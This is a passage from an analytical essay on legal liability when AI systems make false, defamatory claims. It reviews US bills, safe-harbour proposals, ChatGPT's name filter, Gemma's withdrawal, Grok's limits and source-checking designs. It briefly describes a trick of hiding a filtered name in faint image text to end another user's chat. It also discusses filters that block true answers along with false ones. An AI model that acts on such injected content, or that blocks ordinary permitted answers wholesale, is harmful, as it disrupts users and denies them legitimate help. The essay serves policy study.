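Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023. The bill would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims based on generative AI (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies*, 2023). An attempt to pass it on the Senate floor failed, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*). The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

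The bill would have removed developers' immunity, but Moran would still have had to prove negligence. For statements about private people, then, it would have given developers much the same incentives as the negligence rule. Public figures would have had to prove actual malice, which often depends on showing that the company received a complaint, so for them the effect would have been closer to liability after notice. The bill might therefore have led a company to check what its system says about roofers but not what it says about senators.

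The R Street Institute warns in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* that the bill could stop the next digital revolution before it starts. This warning applies more to full publisher liability than to negligence, though under negligence juries might still treat every serious error as carelessness, and even a careful company would have to pay its lawyers. In *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli expects start-ups to suffer most because they have the least money for litigation and compliance. A small company may pay nearly as much as a large one to build a checking system, although its outputs reach fewer people and do less harm.

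The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design or a failure to warn. A design claim often depends on whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost, so this too is closest to negligence. Moran could point to checking as the safer design. Failure-to-warn claims would encourage less useful changes, because a company can add a warning to every answer without making any of them more accurate.

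In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, former congressman Brad Carson urged Congress to pass legislation by Hawley and Durbin clarifying that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Like the lawmakers who wrote Section 230, Carson thinks it already excludes chatbot output, but he fears lower courts will follow *Zeran* and extend the immunity to it.

Other proposals would end Section 230. Cistulli describes a 2024 initiative to make it expire in 2025. A House committee held a hearing on the initiative in May 2024, but Congress did not adopt it, and courts were still applying the statute in November 2026. Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children’s Safety* (2026) describes continuing attempts to reform the statute in its thirtieth year.

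A full repeal is hard to place among the five rules because it would also affect the website that hosts the original review. The common law would apply again, including the unresolved conflict between *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont*. A website that only stored reviews might be liable only after notice, while one that moderated or summarised them might be liable as a publisher. Unless Congress replaced the statute, repeal could bring back the penalty for moderation.

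More recent proposals deal mainly with other dangers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty resembles negligence, but the government would enforce it and it is aimed at catastrophes, so it would do little for a roofer. Nicholas Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm that their agents cause. Moran would be such a third party if an AI agent posted the accusation.

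None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

In the Take It Down Act, Congress adopted a notice-based rule that makes platforms liable if they fail to remove certain intimate images after being notified, according to The Regulatory Review. The James Madison Institute's proposal would apply a similar rule to false statements by AI systems. The two remaining rules are more likely to come from courts than from Congress. A judge who protected copied text but no paraphrases would create near-immunity for verbatim quotation, and a judge who treated all output as information from users would leave Moran with only the user to sue.

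### Safe harbours for careful developers

Some scholars would protect developers only if they take precautions. Louis Shaheen proposes requiring preventive measures for Section 230 protection, according to The Regulatory Review. Cistulli would vary a company's obligations by its size and the risk of its system, include a good-faith provision, and allow supervised experiments.

When AI output defames someone, Henderson and colleagues would ask whether the developer used standard practices to reduce the risk, rather than ask about state of mind. A developer that followed an agreed list of best practices would be safe from liability. The list might bar search engines from relying on purely generated text when they claim to identify things on the internet. It might also include human feedback, procedures for correcting persistent errors, and special limits on sensitive topics.

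This is essentially negligence with the standard written down in advance. Its main advantage is that a company would know what it has to do before it builds a system, and a judge might be able to dismiss a case without a long dispute about reasonable care. Early dismissal matters because, in the worked example, even modest legal costs made refusing cheaper than checking.

It would also remove an odd feature of current law, under which a politician with strong evidence that a developer was careless may still lose for lack of actual malice. But the Supreme Court based the actual malice rule on the First Amendment, so Congress could not simply abolish it for AI output if that output is protected speech. Henderson and colleagues think the constitutional limits "seem less applicable to AIs", but no court has settled the point.

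It is also hard to decide which measures a safe harbour should require. If the requirements are too easy to satisfy, companies will do the minimum, and if nobody updates them, companies will keep using old methods after better ones appear. Most of the research that Henderson and colleagues discuss is about making models more truthful or more faithful to their sources. A safe harbour based only on how rarely a system invents things would protect a provider whose software turned the customer's accusation into a confident summary, as long as the accusation was in the review.

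## What developers have done, and which safeguards address repeated claims

Scholars have proposed safe harbours that would reward developers for checking claims, but companies that faced public complaints have mostly responded by restricting their systems. Between 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI, Apple, Google and xAI each blocked a name or a kind of request, or switched off a feature or a model.

### Names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

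In late November 2024, when people asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it began an answer, deleted the text and showed an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five that still ended the chat in early December: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A filter outside the model stopped the output whenever one of these names came up, whatever the topic.

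Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person whose name OpenAI filtered in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he was a whistleblower on corporate misconduct. He gave OpenAI 28 days to act, and in April 2023 it agreed to filter out the false statements. But the filter that Ars Technica found a few months later blocked his name altogether, so ChatGPT also stopped giving the true account.

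The filter affected people who had never complained. Anyone else called David Mayer had trouble using ChatGPT, and so did a teacher who wanted help sorting a class list that included a student of that name. Riley Goodside, an engineer, showed that an attacker could end someone's session by hiding the name in faint type in a picture of an equation. The filter did not cover OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, so a home-repairs website using the same model could still have shown its customers the false story about Hood.

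OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). It did not explain why ChatGPT would not say the other names. Ars Technica attributes those blocks to complaints about invented claims, but Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls this speculation.

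No single explanation fits the whole list. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, but he never sued, and he says OpenAI never contacted him. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI, yet ChatGPT still printed his name. Scorza is an Italian lawyer who tests data-protection rules using himself as the test case, so a privacy request might explain his entry. Hood's case is the only one with a documented legal threat followed by a filter.

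### Apple's news alerts and Google's Gemma

Apple's iPhone software condensed news alerts into short summaries that appeared to come from the news organisations' own apps. In December 2024, BBC readers received a false summary stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained that month, and in January Apple promised an update to make the software's role clearer. After more criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps but kept them for other apps, in italics.

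The suspension removed accurate news summaries as well as false ones, but readers lost little because they could still read the publishers' own headlines. The BBC complained as a misquoted source, not as the subject of the story. Its position was like that of the customer whose claim of overcharging was turned into a claim of fraud.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma, a model that anyone can download and run, was less drastic than it looked. In a letter dated 30 October 2025, Blackburn (2025), a US senator from Tennessee, complained about Gemma's answer to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma had described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign. There was no such accusation, and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles. As with "Is Moran a fraudster?", the person asking mentioned only the crime, and the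 model added the details.

Google announced the next day that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, though it had never meant the model for consumers. It said it wanted "to prevent confusion". Gemma remained available through Google's API, and the model itself did not change.

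In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) objected that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma and that the withdrawal did not affect the hundreds of applications developers had built it into. She argued that Google knew how to prevent such answers, because Gemini, its main chatbot, did not invent the accusation when asked the same question. One question is weak evidence for that, especially since Robby Starbuck's complaint accuses Gemini of similar inventions. But her comparison suggests that Google had put a less protected model on a website that ordinary people could reach.

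### Limits on Grok and AI Overviews

On 9 January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real women and children, xAI limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). This restriction fit the problem poorly, because subscribers could still ask for such pictures and everyone else was blocked from creating even harmless images such as landscapes.

Later that month, xAI barred everyone from using Grok's account on X to edit images of real people in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to DW. These limits targeted the harm more directly, although the first also blocks harmless edits, such as a swimwear shop changing the colour of a model's bikini. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* judged the limits a partial success at best. It also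 described a newer setting that lets people stop Grok from editing photos they upload, but only when the request is made by tagging Grok in a reply.

Google's changes to AI Overviews were the narrowest. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that the summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so a sick person might think their results were fine. Google then removed the summaries for particular search phrases but not for other health searches, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). The Guardian found that "lft reference range", a shorter version of the query, still produced a summary. Storyboard18 reported that this summary also disappeared within hours. Google would not discuss individual removals but said that it acts when summaries lack context, according to IBTimes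 UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

Blocking a phrase barely affects other users, but it protects the victim only when someone types that phrase. If Google blocked summaries for "Lee Moran fraud", a homeowner who typed "is Lee Moran honest" might still get the accusation. The Munich court had a similar concern when it found a risk of repetition even though Google's summaries of the two publishers had changed.

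### Publicity, regulation or fear of a lawsuit

Most of these episodes cannot establish whether liability makes developers careful or overcautious, because the developers faced several kinds of pressure at once.

Gemma is the clearest example. Starbuck had sued Google that October, partly over Gemma's output. On 29 October, Blackburn questioned a Google vice president about his case at a Senate hearing. She then sent her letter, and Google removed the model from AI Studio on 31 October. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, thought the letter probably prompted the removal but found Google vague about its reasons. Google might have removed the model because of the lawsuit, the senator or the press coverage, or for the reason it gave.

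xAI acted amid worldwide condemnation, an investigation by California's attorney general, and blocks or inquiries in several other countries, according to LexisNexis. Its geographical limits are the best sign in any of these cases that law shaped the design, since the software behaves differently where the images are illegal. But they point to bans on the images, not to fear of paying damages. The BBC's account of Apple's decision mentions no lawsuit at all, only complaints about accuracy and trust.

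These are also only the cases that reporters noticed. Corrections that a company quietly makes after an email go unreported, so the public record probably exaggerates how much publicity a correction requires. Still, Hood, the BBC and Blackburn all got a response within weeks, Blackburn within about a day. A roofer's complaint is more likely to end like James Keene's, which he says did not stop the claim from returning a year later.

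### Keeping the attribution and linking to the source

The simplest alternative to blocking, for a review site, is to keep the words "one reviewer alleges" in its summaries. A developer can instruct the model to include them, or train it on summaries that do, but neither method is fully reliable. In a stricter design, the software first turns each review into a record of the claim, the review it came from and the number of reviewers who made it. It then writes only from those records and rejects any sentence about a crime that does not begin with the source.

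This should prevent (d), the bare statement that Moran has a fraud conviction, but not (c), which still republishes the accusation. The attribution can also be lost if a second company's chatbot retrieves the summary and credits the home-repairs website instead of the reviewer. Readers will probably trust a website more than one anonymous customer. Apple's alerts, by contrast, kept a source, but the summary was wrong, so the BBC's logo made a false headline more believable.

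Quoting the review with a link gives readers the original wording and context. A quotation is also easier to verify than a paraphrase, because ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear on the linked page. That check would have rejected Gemma's links to error pages, but it would not detect a quotation that omits the sentence clearing Moran.

A link helps only readers who open it, and most of the evidence on how many do comes from surveys. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 54% of people in the countries it surveyed had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week. Of these, 33% said they always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

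In the institute's 2026 survey of news habits, 4% of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder. Press Gazette reports that the figure was 42% among people who use chatbots for news, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Together, the two figures imply that roughly one in ten respondents uses chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users in an Ipsos survey in Britain said they click through.

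All of these people reported their own habits and may have overstated them. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) refers to studies showing that users almost never click on the sources in AI Overviews. Even if the South Korean figure is right, more than four in ten of those users do not regularly open the source. If they read "Moran has a fraud conviction" and didn't open the link beside it, they would not learn that the claim rests on one anonymous review.

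### Does the summary follow from the review?

A source check compares a finished summary with the text it came from. In a typical design, the software splits the summary into factual claims, and a second model estimates whether the source supports each one. The software then deletes or rewrites unsupported claims.

Suppose a review falsely says "Moran has a fraud conviction" and the draft summary says "Moran has a fraud conviction and spent two years in prison." The check removes the claim about prison because the review doesn't mention it, but keeps the conviction because the review states it. Customers still read a false accusation of crime even though the check worked correctly. A more accurate second model would not prevent this, because the error is in the review.

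The result depends on how the developer describes the source to the second model. If the source is just the text of the review, the bare statement in (d) passes, since the two sentences are identical. If the developer instead describes the source as "A customer wrote that Moran has a fraud conviction", the bare statement should fail, because a customer writing something does not make it true. The attributed summary in (c) still passes. With this change, a source check can catch a missing attribution as well as an invented detail. To detect that the claim about the conviction is false, the software would need a different source, such as court records.

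Choosing reputable sources helps less than one might expect. In June 2025, The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au both carried a false story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had given News.com.au a score of 100 out of 100. Chatbots repeated the story as fact, and checking their answers against those articles would not have caught the error. Google told The Decoder that AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", so even if they worked perfectly, they would reflect the false review of Moran.

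This difference matters when interpreting measurements of how closely AI systems follow their sources. One of the largest studies is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, working with the BBC. Twenty-two media organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. According to Pew Research Center, 81% of about 3,000 answers had some problem, and 45% had at least one significant problem.

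The 45% includes sourcing problems, so it does not measure how often answers departed from their sources. EBU (2025) reported significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, and sourcing problems explain most of that result. If the four assistants answered equal numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of all answers. That figure is more relevant to Moran, but it mixes two kinds of error, since an outdated answer may match an old article exactly. The broadcasters also found improvement since an earlier BBC study, and companies have replaced many of the tested models.

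In a newer analysis for the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews when the feature ran on Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that 91% of the answers were correct, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers. So only about 40% of all the answers were both correct and supported. Some of the unsupported answers may have come from pages that the software read but did not link to.

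This suggests that a strict source check could reject many true answers. A check against the linked pages alone would have rejected about half of the answers even though they were true. A provider might reasonably apply the check only to damaging claims about named people, where withholding an answer usually matters less than giving a false one.

### When the question contains the accusation

A stranger who asks "Why did Moran go to prison?" assumes that Moran went to prison. To challenge a false premise, the software has to identify the assumption, look for evidence before answering, and tell the user if the evidence contradicts the assumption or if it finds none.

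NewsGuard tests chatbots with false claims circulating in the news. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* (2024) describes NewsGuard's three types of prompt. One asks neutrally about the claim, another assumes it is true and asks for more, and a third openly seeks disinformation. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

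The tools repeated more falsehoods, but they also gave more good answers, which the headline figure doesn't show. In August 2024, they gave no answer 31% of the time. A year later they always answered, because they had begun to search the web. If every answer not counted as repeating the false claim was free of it, the share of good answers rose from 51% to 65%. Someone looking for information might well prefer the later versions, though someone whom a chatbot might accuse would probably have preferred the 2024 ones.

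*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, August 2026) reports more encouraging results from a more recent test. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on state propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery. Russia had shelled the monastery in June, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot caught the false premise, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Across the whole test, the chatbots mostly pushed back on the propaganda. The AI summaries on search pages did so less often, but still in a majority of cases.

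The two tests used different falsehoods and different prompts, so the difference between their results does not measure a year's progress. Both also used claims that journalists had investigated, so a search for the monastery finds reports of who shelled it. But no newspaper has reported that a roofer called Lee Moran has no conviction, and a search for him may find only the false review. A chatbot could therefore do well on NPR's questions and still answer "Yes" when asked whether Moran is a fraudster.

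When an accusation is about a private person, the best available answer may be that the system found no court record of a conviction. This answer leaves out the review and claims no more than the search supports, but it can still mislead if the records are incomplete. A developer that trains its model to challenge every accusation would also make it tell real fraud victims that they are mistaken.

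### Filtering claims and keeping logs

ChatGPT's name filter would be a poor remedy for Moran. It would stop Moran from using the chatbot to write invoices under that name, and it would affect everyone else called Lee Moran. The accusation could still appear in an answer that referred only to "the roofer on Mill Street". Volokh's proposal to block only the reported claim would remove far less.

Providers can use logs to trace a false statement to its source, although logs do not prevent one. For a public summary, a useful log would contain the source reviews, the model version, the exact output and the time. The provider could also use it to find every other summary that drew on the same review. Running the prompt again is a poor substitute because a model can produce a different answer each time.

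Keeping such records for review summaries raises few privacy problems, since the reviews are already public. Private chats raise more, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and disputes. A provider that stores all these chats for years in case someone sues creates a new risk for its users. It could keep only the chats in which its software detected an accusation against a named person, although those are often the ones users would most want deleted.

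The original developer also can't access logs when other people run its model themselves. Google, for example, has no record of what a downloaded copy of Gemma writes on another company's computers. Anyone defamed by that copy would have to find out which company was running it, and that company may not have kept any logs.
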